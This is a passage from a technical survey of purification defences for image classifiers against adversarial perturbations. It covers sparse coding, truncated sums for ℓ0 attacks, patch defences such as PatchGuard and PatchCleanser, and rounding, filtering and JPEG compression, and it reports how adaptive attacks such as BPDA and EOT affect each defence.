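*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) combines the selection of large coefficients with rounding for CIFAR-10. Its front end cuts each image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels and compares each patch with a dictionary of 500 patterns learned from clean images. It keeps the coefficients of the 50 patterns that match best, drops 95% of these at random, and replaces each remaining coefficient with its sign if it is at least three times as large as any change the attacker could make to it. The attacker can switch a pattern on or off but cannot reverse its sign. A small decoder network then turns this code into an image-sized array for the classifier.

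The threshold depends on the budget, as in the likelihood-ratio rule, but the defence needs no class templates and uses only clean images for training. Bakiskan and colleagues attacked it in several ways at ε = 8/255, using EOT to handle the randomness:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| BPDA with the identity for the whole front end and decoder | 79.5% |
| BPDA with a smooth curve for the rounding only | 61.3% |
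| Perturbations made for a substitute system | 39.5% |

The identity is a poor stand-in here because the decoder is not trained to reproduce the image. An evaluator who stopped at this attack would have thought the defence almost perfect. For the substitute system, they kept the dictionary but trained the decoder to reconstruct the original image, which they suggest gave the attack better guidance on which patterns to switch. The attack on the substitute beat the direct attack by 22 points, which should not happen unless the gradients of the real system were misleading. The defence was slightly less robust than adversarial training of the same network, with 39.5% against 42.1%. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it did better than adversarial training at the same budget, with 65.5% against 53.3%, although the small training set may have hurt adversarial training.

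In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues removed the randomness and kept at most 15 patterns per patch. They compared the new version with two networks trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, one using ordinary adversarial training and the other using TRADES, a variant that balances clean and robust accuracy.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
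|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 42.0% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
| TRADES | 75.2% | 42.9% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Sparse coding | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

The front end is five points behind adversarial training under the ℓ∞ attack it was designed to resist, but well ahead under the other two attacks. Bakiskan and colleagues explain that every attack has to switch patterns on or off, whichever norm limits it. If these figures hold, this is a useful advantage.

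The ℓ∞ figure depends heavily on the attack settings. With 40 steps from each of 10 random starts, PGD left 46.9% accuracy. A single run of 1,000 steps was less effective, leaving 57.1%, while 100 starts of 40 steps left 38.4%. Letting gradients flow through 30 patterns instead of 15 lowered this to 37.3%. Because the starting point matters so much, even 100 starts may miss some adversarial examples. Bakiskan and colleagues list transfer attacks among their tests but give no figures for them, although such an attack had lowered the earlier version's accuracy the most. They also report no results for AutoAttack, whose gradient-based attacks would need a smooth replacement for the rounding step.

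## Discarding large changes to a few inputs

An attacker who can change a single number without limit can defeat any linear classifier, including the minimax rule, because they can make any input with a nonzero weight large enough to outweigh all the others. In such attacks, the ℓ0 budget k limits how many inputs the attacker may change but not how far. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who replaces a few words in a text or alters a few features of a malicious program.

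### Truncating the sum

The truncated inner product is a linear score that leaves out the most extreme products:

1. Multiply each input by its weight.
2. Sort the products.
3. Drop the k largest and the k smallest.
4. Add up the rest.

Suppose there are five products, all equal to 1, and a positive sum means the first class. If the attacker changes one product to −100, the plain sum falls from 5 to −96 and the class flips. With k = 1, truncation drops the −100 and one of the 1s, which leaves a sum of 3. The truncated sum would also be 3 if the attacker had changed the product to −1,000,000.

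An attacker who knows about the truncation can still lower the sum, most effectively by replacing the k largest products with very low values. The classifier then drops those low values and the k largest remaining products, so the sum loses the 2k largest of the original products. For example, if k = 1 and the products are 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the truncated sum is 2. If the attacker changes the 3 to −100, the classifier drops the −100 and the 2, and the remaining products add up to −2.

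This worst case gives an exact test. An input from the first class withstands every attack on k coordinates if the sum of its products, excluding the 2k largest, is positive. A proof that no attack within the budget can change the answer for a particular input is called a certificate.

Truncation and the minimax rule protect against opposite attacks. The table gives the scores in the ten-coordinate example for a noiseless input from class A, for which a positive score is correct.

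| Rule | No attack | One coordinate changed without limit | Every coordinate lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear score | 6.25 | as low as the attacker likes | −0.25 |
| Minimax rule | 2 | as low as the attacker likes | 1 |
| Truncated score, k = 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

An attacker can destroy any single coordinate, so the truncated score depends on the nine weak coordinates that the minimax rule ignores. However, small changes to all of them defeat the truncated score.

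### How many changes truncation can absorb

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani build a classifier called FilTrun around this operation. They assume two equally common classes with templates μ and −μ, Gaussian noise, and a defender who knows the templates, the noise and the attacker's budget. They scale the problem so that the best classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time without an attack.

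FilTrun discards a chosen set of input coordinates and then computes a truncated inner product from the rest. Delgosha and colleagues prove that the truncated sum of the attacked input differs from the plain sum of the original by at most 8k times the largest absolute product, and the worst case above tightens this to 2k times that product. Truncation therefore works well when no single product is large, so discarding the most informative coordinates can help. In one of their examples, the first of d coordinates has a mean of d^(−1/3) and the others have means of about d^(−1/2). With a million coordinates, these means are 0.01 and about 0.001. Ignoring lower-order factors, the classifier tolerates about 100 changes if it keeps the first coordinate and about 1,000 if that coordinate is discarded.

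If the noise is independent across coordinates, no classifier does better than FilTrun as d goes to infinity. The proof constructs an attack that makes coordinates useless to any classifier. When a coordinate's value points to the correct class, the attacker sometimes replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1, with a probability chosen so that the coordinate has the same distribution in both classes. When all coordinates are equally informative, this takes about √d changes, ignoring logarithmic factors. FilTrun's error approaches 15.9%, its value without an attack, if the budget is well below √d, and no classifier beats guessing if the budget is well above √d. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) finds the same threshold for many other kinds of independent noise.

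These theorems describe very large inputs and guarantee little at ordinary sizes. With 10,000 equally informative coordinates, √d is 100, but the 2021 formula guarantees only that the error at k = 1 is at most 61%, which is worse than guessing. The exact worst-case error is lower, about 18% at k = 1 and 36% at k = 10. At k = 100, the truncated classifier would be wrong almost every time.

Finding the best coordinates to filter out can take a lot of computation. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, skip this step and choose the weights that minimise the error under attack. They prove that when d is large, in the same Gaussian model with independent noise, such a classifier also tolerates nearly as many changes as any classifier could. The optimisation can still filter out a vulnerable coordinate by setting its weight to zero.

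In practice, a defender has training examples but does not know the true distribution. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, prove that for any distribution, adversarial training finds nearly the best weights for a truncated linear classifier if there is enough data and the attack used in training never misses an adversarial example. This may take a great deal of data. For 784-pixel images, 60,000 training examples and k = 10, the main term in their bound on the excess error is about 1.1 times an unspecified constant, so the bound is uninformative unless that constant is small.

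### Truncated neural networks

Beliaev and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. For MNIST, they used a network of five fully connected layers and replaced each sum in the first layer with a truncated sum, using k = 10. For CIFAR-10, they applied truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, and they describe this version as a heuristic.

The defence combines truncation with adversarial training because each addresses a different problem. Truncation stops a single pixel from dominating a sum, while training finds weights that don't depend too much on any few pixels. On MNIST, neither was enough alone. Adversarial training didn't help the ordinary network, which failed when the attacker changed a single pixel. Truncation without adversarial training helped, but failed completely against 13 or more changed pixels, even when k was raised to match.

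The main attack was Sparse-RS, a random search that queries the model to look for a set of pixels that changes the predicted class when altered. Beliaev and colleagues trained against it with 300 queries per image and tested with up to 5,000. All the networks in the table were adversarially trained.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy | Pixels changed | 300 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
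| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 3, 5 or 8 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 3 | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 5 | 93.6% | 81.8% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 8 | 85.9% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 8 | 52.9% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 8 | 70.7% | 53.1% |

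Truncation barely lowers clean accuracy and improves every result under attack. But most of the accuracies were still falling as the number of queries rose, so a longer search would probably find more adversarial examples. Beliaev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that ordinary networks of this kind fail completely under ℓ0 attacks. If so, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 26.4% accuracy only because the search was limited, and the truncated network's 53.1% may be too high for the same reason. They report no attack that uses the network's gradients or targets the truncation directly.

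The attacker in these tests could set a pixel to as much as 100 times its normal range, to imitate an unlimited change. An ordinary image file cannot hold such values, and a defender could clip them. The second attack, Pointwise, gives an idea of how much these extreme values matter, because it adds only black and white pixels. It adds them at random until the class changes, then restores as many as it can. The table gives the median number of changed pixels it needed.

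| Data and network | Values up to 100 times the range | Values within the range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 11 | 17 |

Clipping pixels to the valid range does nothing against BIM or PGD, but here it would account for most of the gain on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, truncation still makes a large difference.

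Truncation also takes little compute, since it adds only a selection step to the first layer. An earlier MNIST defence, Analysis by Synthesis, runs 50 gradient steps 1,000 times for each prediction. Its published accuracy was 78% against changes to 12 pixels. The Sparse-RS attack reduced this to 45%, and to 0% when the changed values could leave the normal range.

### Patches and small receptive fields

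An adversarial patch is a region of an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, in which the attacker controls every pixel. A patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image contains about 1,000 pixels, while √d is 224, so dropping individual pixels would not work. A defender can instead use the fact that the patch's pixels are all in one place.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, attacked ResNet-50, a standard image network, with patches covering 3% of the image. It misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet images. One reason is the size of its receptive fields, the regions of the image that affect each local feature. They measure 483 × 483 pixels, so the patch can influence most features at once. PatchGuard therefore uses networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17, where each feature depends on only 17 × 17 pixels. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels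 wide and the features s pixels apart, the patch can affect a square of at most

w = (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up,

features on each side. BagNet-17 has 26 × 26 features, 8 pixels apart. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, can therefore reach at most 6 × 6 of them, or 36 out of 676.

Each feature provides some evidence for every class. An ordinary network averages this evidence, so an attacker can win with a few enormous values. PatchGuard instead treats each class as follows:

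1. Clip negative evidence to zero, so that a patch cannot cancel evidence elsewhere in the image.
2. Find the w × w window with the most evidence for the class.
3. Remove that window and add up the rest.

The classifier picks the class with the most evidence left after masking. For example, suppose a single row has ten features and the window covers two. Each feature gives 3 units of evidence for the correct class and 1 for a wrong class. If the attacker controls two neighbouring features and gives the wrong class 100 units in each, the mask removes both and leaves that class with 8. The attacker might instead keep these two values low enough for the mask to fall elsewhere, but the mask then removes at least as much evidence as the attacker added, so the wrong class still has at most 8. The correct class can lose two windows, one to the attacker and one to the mask, which still leaves it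 with at least 18, so this attack cannot succeed.

PatchGuard's certificate repeats the comparison for every possible patch position and every wrong class. As with truncation, the correct class must have enough evidence left after losing some to the attacker and some to the defence, so an image whose evidence all lies in one small area cannot be certified. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and can certify. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound.

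*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier certified defence, limits each feature's influence without removing any features. It passes each value u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. A corrupted feature can therefore add at most 2 to another class's score relative to the correct class's. If the patch can reach 36 features, it cannot change a correct prediction when the correct class leads by more than 72 on the remaining features.

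Xiang and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Patches covered 2.4% of the image for CIFAR-10 and 2% for the other two datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Defence | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet | 99.6% / none | 76.1% / none | 97.0% / none |
| Clipped BagNet | 94.9% / 60.9% | 49.5% / 7.1% | 84.2% / 9.3% |
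| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 95.0% / 86.7% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 47.3% |

Removing the suspicious window works much better than clipping it, although part of PatchGuard's advantage comes from training the network for certification. PatchGuard certified more CIFAR-10 images (57.7%) when it masked the votes of a network that processes one narrow band of the image at a time. That version took 404 milliseconds per ImageNette image, compared with 17 for PatchGuard with BagNet-17 and 12 for an undefended ResNet-50.

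The loss of clean accuracy comes mostly from the small receptive fields. On ImageNet, BagNet-17 scores 56.5% before any masking, nearly 20 points below ResNet-50. Masking lowers accuracy by only about two more points, so PatchGuard can mask every image, whether or not it looks suspicious. When Xiang and colleagues masked an ImageNette image only if one window held more than 60% of the evidence for a class, clean accuracy rose by half a point, but certified accuracy fell from 86.7% to 38.7%.

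### Clipping feature norms

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, wanted a defence for ordinary networks with large receptive fields. They studied universal patches, which the attacker designs to work on any image and in any position. Such a patch has to outweigh whatever else is in the picture, and they found that it does so by producing feature vectors with very large norms (Euclidean lengths) at its own location. Their defence shortens any vector f at position (i, j) that is longer than α times the average length over all positions:

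new length = min(‖f‖, α × average length).

The direction of the vector stays the same. This step comes after each block of layers, with α usually between 1.0 and 1.2. It adds about 5% to the computation in ResNet-50 and has no parameters to train.

They attacked the complete system, including the clipping, with two methods for making universal patches. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and α = 1.1, clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.3%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to about 59.5%. On CIFAR-10, clipping raised accuracy under attack from about 28% to 55%, and adding a form of adversarial training raised it to about 68%. Patches made for one image at a time were stronger, reducing accuracy from 58.3% to 50.6% in a test on ImageNet with α = 1.0.

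Unlike PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet, this method has no certificate. A patch can affect features across most of the image, so no part of the evidence is guaranteed to be unaffected. The limit also depends on the average vector length, which includes the attacker's vector. Suppose 48 of 49 vectors have length 1 and the patch produces one of length 50. The average is 2, so with α = 1 the defence shortens the long vector to 2. If the patch could produce a vector of length 1,000, the limit would rise to about 21. Clipping therefore greatly weakens the patch but does not put a fixed bound on its influence. The 59.5% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so comparing it with PatchGuard's certified 26.0% would be misleading.

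All three patch defences work on features inside the network, so a defender cannot simply place them in front of an existing classifier. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) makes this objection to PatchGuard and feature-norm clipping, and proposes a true purifier in which one network locates the patch and another fills the area in from its surroundings. Chen and Wei report recovering 57% of attacked inputs on average, compared with 37% for earlier defences, but they offer no certificate either.

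### Masking the image instead of the features

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and two colleagues published in 2022, provides a certificate for any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct class under every mask and every pair of masks.

PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each single mask. The mask that hides the patch gives the correct class, so if all the predictions agree, they are correct. If they disagree, PatchCleanser takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. A wrong prediction from a mask that leaves the patch visible changes to the correct class when an added mask hides the patch, whereas the prediction from the mask that hides the patch stays the same throughout. PatchCleanser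 therefore accepts a minority prediction only if it never changes, and otherwise returns the majority prediction.

The classifier can have large receptive fields, but it has to run many times. With 36 masks there are 666 single masks and pairs, so this is one-pass purification only in a loose sense. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks, placed so that k of them hide any patch of a known size. It reports up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. Its voting rule returns a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none. This rule can apparently fail if a patch lets one extra masked image keep the correct class and sends all the others to the same wrong class. The correct class then appears k + 1 times, and the majority can be wrong.

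Masking also requires an image to remain recognisable with parts missing. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, after which 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images covered by the defence's own masks:

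| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

They made the patches for the undefended network, so 85.7% is probably optimistic. Robust accuracy on these images must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%.

The defender needs a clean image and its correct label to compute PatchCleanser's certificate, but has neither once the system is in use. *MRCert* (2026) describes the first masking defence that can certify its answer for an image that may already contain a patch. Defending against several patches at once remains harder. *DetectorGuard* (2021) notes that PatchGuard's masking has only limited robustness against multiple patches, and *SpaNN* (2025) observes that many defences either assume a single patch or become too slow when there are more.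 SpaNN's method needs the same amount of computation however many patches there are, but it only detects them and does not recover the correct class.

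## Quantising, smoothing and compressing images

Masking a patch can take dozens of runs of the classifier. Much cheaper purifiers use operations found in any photo editor, which need no training and work with any classifier. Each relies on an assumption about the perturbation:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. It assumes that the attacker's changes are small compared with the gap between levels.
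- Median and Gaussian filters replace each pixel with a summary of its neighbourhood. They assume that the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel while the picture varies more slowly.
- JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. It assumes that the perturbation consists mostly of such detail.

### What rounding does to a small change

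An image file usually stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Reducing this to b bits leaves 2ᵇ levels from 0 to 1, with a gap of Δ = 1/(2ᵇ − 1) between neighbouring levels. Each value moves to the nearest level, so the thresholds lie halfway between levels.

Suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker raises one of them by ε, which is smaller than Δ. The rounded value changes only if there is a threshold within ε above the original value. The thresholds are Δ apart, so the probability of this is ε/Δ. The rounded value then jumps by a whole Δ, and the average movement is

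(ε/Δ) × Δ = ε,

the same as without rounding. For ε = 0.02:

| Bits | Gap Δ | Pixels that cross a threshold | Movement of each | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 62% | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 30% | 0.067 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 14% | 0.143 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |

In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, the attack lowered the score by 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. With 3-bit rounding, about 1,400 pixels cross a rounding threshold and each lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.143, so the total reduction is again about 2. Random variation around this total is only about 0.05, so rounding fails here even when the attacker doesn't know it is being used.

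Under an ℓ2 budget, rounding can even help an informed attacker. Without rounding, a shift of 2 takes a change of 0.02 in all 10,000 pixels, which has an ℓ2 norm of 2. With 3-bit rounding, the attacker can get the same shift by changing only the 1,400 or so pixels already within 0.02 of a threshold, each just enough to cross it. The norm is then about 0.43. Transformations of this kind are commonly called *feature squeezing*, and *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, warns that a badly built squeezer may enlarge the perturbation.

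The calculation changes if pixel values are not spread evenly. In MNIST's handwritten digits, most pixels are almost black or almost white. With 1-bit rounding the only threshold is at 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8. Only the grey pixels at the edges of the pen strokes can cross the threshold. MNIST pixels already form the well-separated clusters that the polarising front end had to be trained to produce. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, which is why rounding can look excellent on digits and poor on photographs.

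### Median and Gaussian filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. If a 3 × 3 window contains eight values between 50 and 58 and the attacker sets the ninth to 255, the median stays between 50 and 58. The attacker has to change at least five of the nine values to control the result completely. The filter therefore works well against large, scattered changes, but an attacker can respond by clustering them.

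A median filter may not remove small changes to every pixel. If the attacker raises every value in the window by ε, the median also rises by ε.

A Gaussian filter averages the pixels in a window, giving nearer ones more weight, and a mean filter weights them all equally. Both cancel changes that alternate in sign. For a checkerboard of +ε and −ε, a 5 × 5 mean filter leaves ε/25, because the window contains thirteen changes of one sign and twelve of the other. If all 25 changes have the same sign, the filter leaves the full ε.

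Smoothing can still make a classifier more robust if the classifier gives fine detail more weight than its usefulness justifies. In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose each weight is the sum of a constant 0.005 and an alternating ±0.01. The weights are then 0.015 and −0.005, with an average size of 0.01, so the attacker can still shift the score by 2. A perfect blur removes the alternating part and halves the largest possible shift to 1. If the constant part supplied 1.2 of the clean score of 1.5, the blurred image scores at least 0.2 under any attack and keeps its class. If more of the useful evidence was in the fine detail and the constant part supplied only 0.8, the attacker can lower the score to −0.2 and change the class.

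### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tested rounding and median filters on three datasets. The attacks included FGSM, BIM and three Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for small perturbations in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms respectively. Xu et al. computed the perturbations against the undefended classifier, using 100 images from each dataset. The table gives accuracy, and its Carlini–Wagner results are for the versions that target the class listed after the correct one.

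| Dataset and purifier | Clean | FGSM | BIM | C&W ℓ∞ | C&W ℓ2 | C&W ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 99.4% | 54% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.3% | 92% | 87% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 99.0% | 59% | 14% | 43% | 51% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, none | 94.8% | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 93.1% | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 89.3% | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
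| ImageNet, none | 69.7% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 68.0% | 5% | 4% | 66% | 84% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 65.4% | 22% | 28% | 75% | 81% | 85% |

The results mostly fit the assumptions behind each filter. On MNIST, rounding undoes most small changes but fails against every ℓ0 attack, while the median filter does best against large changes to a few pixels. On the photographs, rounding hardly helps against FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks still succeed because their perturbations are larger. That does not explain BIM's success on CIFAR-10, where its perturbations were smaller on average than those of the Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ attack in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

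Xu and colleagues did not propose using a single filter as a defence, because an attacker could exploit the filter itself. With 1-bit rounding, for example, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose before it reaches the classifier.

They used the filters to build a detector instead. It runs the classifier on the original image and on each filtered copy, then scores each copy by adding up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. Scores range from 0 to 2, and the detector flags an image if its largest score exceeds a threshold that about 5% of clean images exceed. It caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, again from attackers who did not know about it.

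He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the filters and an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of both. They included the median filter in the gradient computation. For rounding, they ran an optimiser on the network without the rounding step, checked whether each intermediate image was misclassified once rounded, and kept the smallest successful perturbation from several random starts. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations.

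| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 for MNIST, 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector using rounding and a 2 × 2 median filter | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filters did not make the attacker's task harder. A 5 × 5 filter on MNIST made it much easier, reducing the average perturbation to 0.612. However, these are ℓ2 attacks, so they do not directly test the filters against ℓ0 attacks, where median filtering is strongest.

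Rounding did increase the size of the perturbations, by a factor of 2.8 on MNIST and 4.4 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST increase fits the calculation above, but the CIFAR-10 increase does not. Part of the increase probably arose because the attack did not take into account where the thresholds were. The last row of the table supports this. To evade the combined detector, a perturbation nearly always has to fool the classifier on the rounded image too, and a size of 0.601 was enough for that. The attack on rounding alone therefore used larger perturbations than necessary.

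On CIFAR-10, the detector even rated the adversarial images less suspicious than the originals, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

In reply, Xu and colleagues ran the attack against their final MNIST detector, which had a different network and a far lower threshold (0.0029 instead of 0.3076). The attack succeeded on 68% of the images, often by making changes a person would notice. When they clipped the finished perturbations to ±0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This is a weak test of ℓ∞ robustness because an attack that stayed within the limit from the start might have found other perturbations. The test also covered only MNIST, the dataset that suits rounding best.

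A detector of this kind also has to cope with ordinary images that react strongly to filtering. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) used a median filter to look for attacks on systems that recognise AI-generated pictures. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. For attacks on one such system, the AUROC was 0.997 when the ordinary images were unaltered fakes, but 0.530, hardly better than chance, when they were real photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 80. Many images on the internet are JPEGs, so such a detector would raise many false alarms.

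### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding also rounds pixel values, but it gives each one to the network as a string of binary digits. With ten levels, there is one digit for each of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A digit is 1 if the value is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to stop the network from behaving linearly, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed linear behaviour for adversarial examples.

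Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% with adversarial training, against their own attack designed for the discrete code. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attacked the same system using BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of each step. Accuracy fell to 1% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network.

The rounding calculation suggests why the encoding gave so little protection. If pixel values are spread evenly and there are ten levels, a change of 0.031 flips a digit for about 31% of the pixel values, and each flip moves a network input all the way from 0 to 1.

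With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives an ordinary network. In the developers' own tests, perturbations made for a different, adversarially trained network had reduced accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attack without access to the system had done better than their attack with full access.

### How JPEG compression works

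JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform grey to the finest alternation of light and dark. The discrete cosine transform computes each pattern's coefficient without losing information. JPEG then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The step sizes are larger for fine patterns because people notice errors in them less. At quality 50, the standard brightness table uses a step size of 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest.

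Compression can remove one perturbation and preserve another with the same ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker adds a checkerboard of +4 and −4 to a uniform mid-grey block of 64 pixels, with values on a scale from 0 to 255, every coefficient rounds to zero and the perturbation disappears. If the attacker instead raises all 64 pixels by 4, the coefficient of the uniform pattern rises by 32, which is exactly two quantisation steps, so the decoded block is still 4 levels brighter.

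In most photographs, the coefficients of the finest patterns are close to zero, so JPEG's rounding removes small changes to them, as rounding pixel values does on MNIST. With a budget of 4, no perturbation can move the finest pattern's coefficient by more than about 26, and the coefficient would have to be 49.5 from zero to survive rounding. The coefficients of coarse patterns vary widely from block to block, so some are always near a rounding threshold. Changes to coarse patterns therefore survive on average, as they do on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are spread evenly.

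### JPEG before and after adaptive attacks

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls JPEG compression a natural way to defend against perturbations, since image viewers commonly include it. Early results were modest. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which compression at quality 10, which visibly damages a picture, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale.

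Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared several transformations on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They tested rounding, JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, and two more elaborate methods. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills them in with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. It is not one-pass, because it requires an optimisation for every image. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. They reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the full defence, and 90% by someone who knew neither. They attributed this strength to randomness and to steps that have no gradient.

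An attacker can get around both obstacles. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used BPDA with the identity against rounding and JPEG compression, EOT against random cropping, and both methods together against the elaborate transformations. The strongest defence had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. Its accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and the model predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class every time.

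More recent classifiers have not changed this. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tested JPEG at quality 50 with four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. The adaptive attacks had a budget of 4/255 and used PGD and AutoAttack combined with BPDA and EOT.

| Network with JPEG | Clean | PGD, unaware of JPEG | AutoAttack, unaware | Both attacks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
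| ResNet-v2 | 45.0% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.7% | 37.6% | 7.6% | 0% |
| DeiT-S | 81.0% | 19.1% | 28.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.1% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 0% |

Even the attacks made without knowledge of the defence defeated JPEG on most images. Milder compression usually gave less protection against PGD. At quality 75, DeiT-S kept only 2.7% accuracy and ViT-B/16 only 8.5%. The clean accuracy of ResNet-v2 is surprisingly low, since other researchers have compressed images much further with less loss of accuracy. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of only 189 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the zeros in the last column are more reliable.

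### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Researchers often justify smoothing and compression by saying that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, meaning they alternate over short distances. Guesmi and Shafique describe JPEG as reducing high-frequency perturbations. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), a paper on preventing people from turning others' photographs into videos, describes JPEG and added noise in similar terms.

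Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, made PGD perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images at five budgets and cut 500,000 small patches from them. Within a patch, the changes averaged close to zero and were roughly symmetric around it, so a blur should cancel much of the perturbation. They applied a 5 × 5 Gaussian filter seven times, which amounts to one wider blur, and accuracy under PGD at 16/255 rose to 44.9%. Clean accuracy fell as they added passes, because the blur also removed details that the classifier needed.

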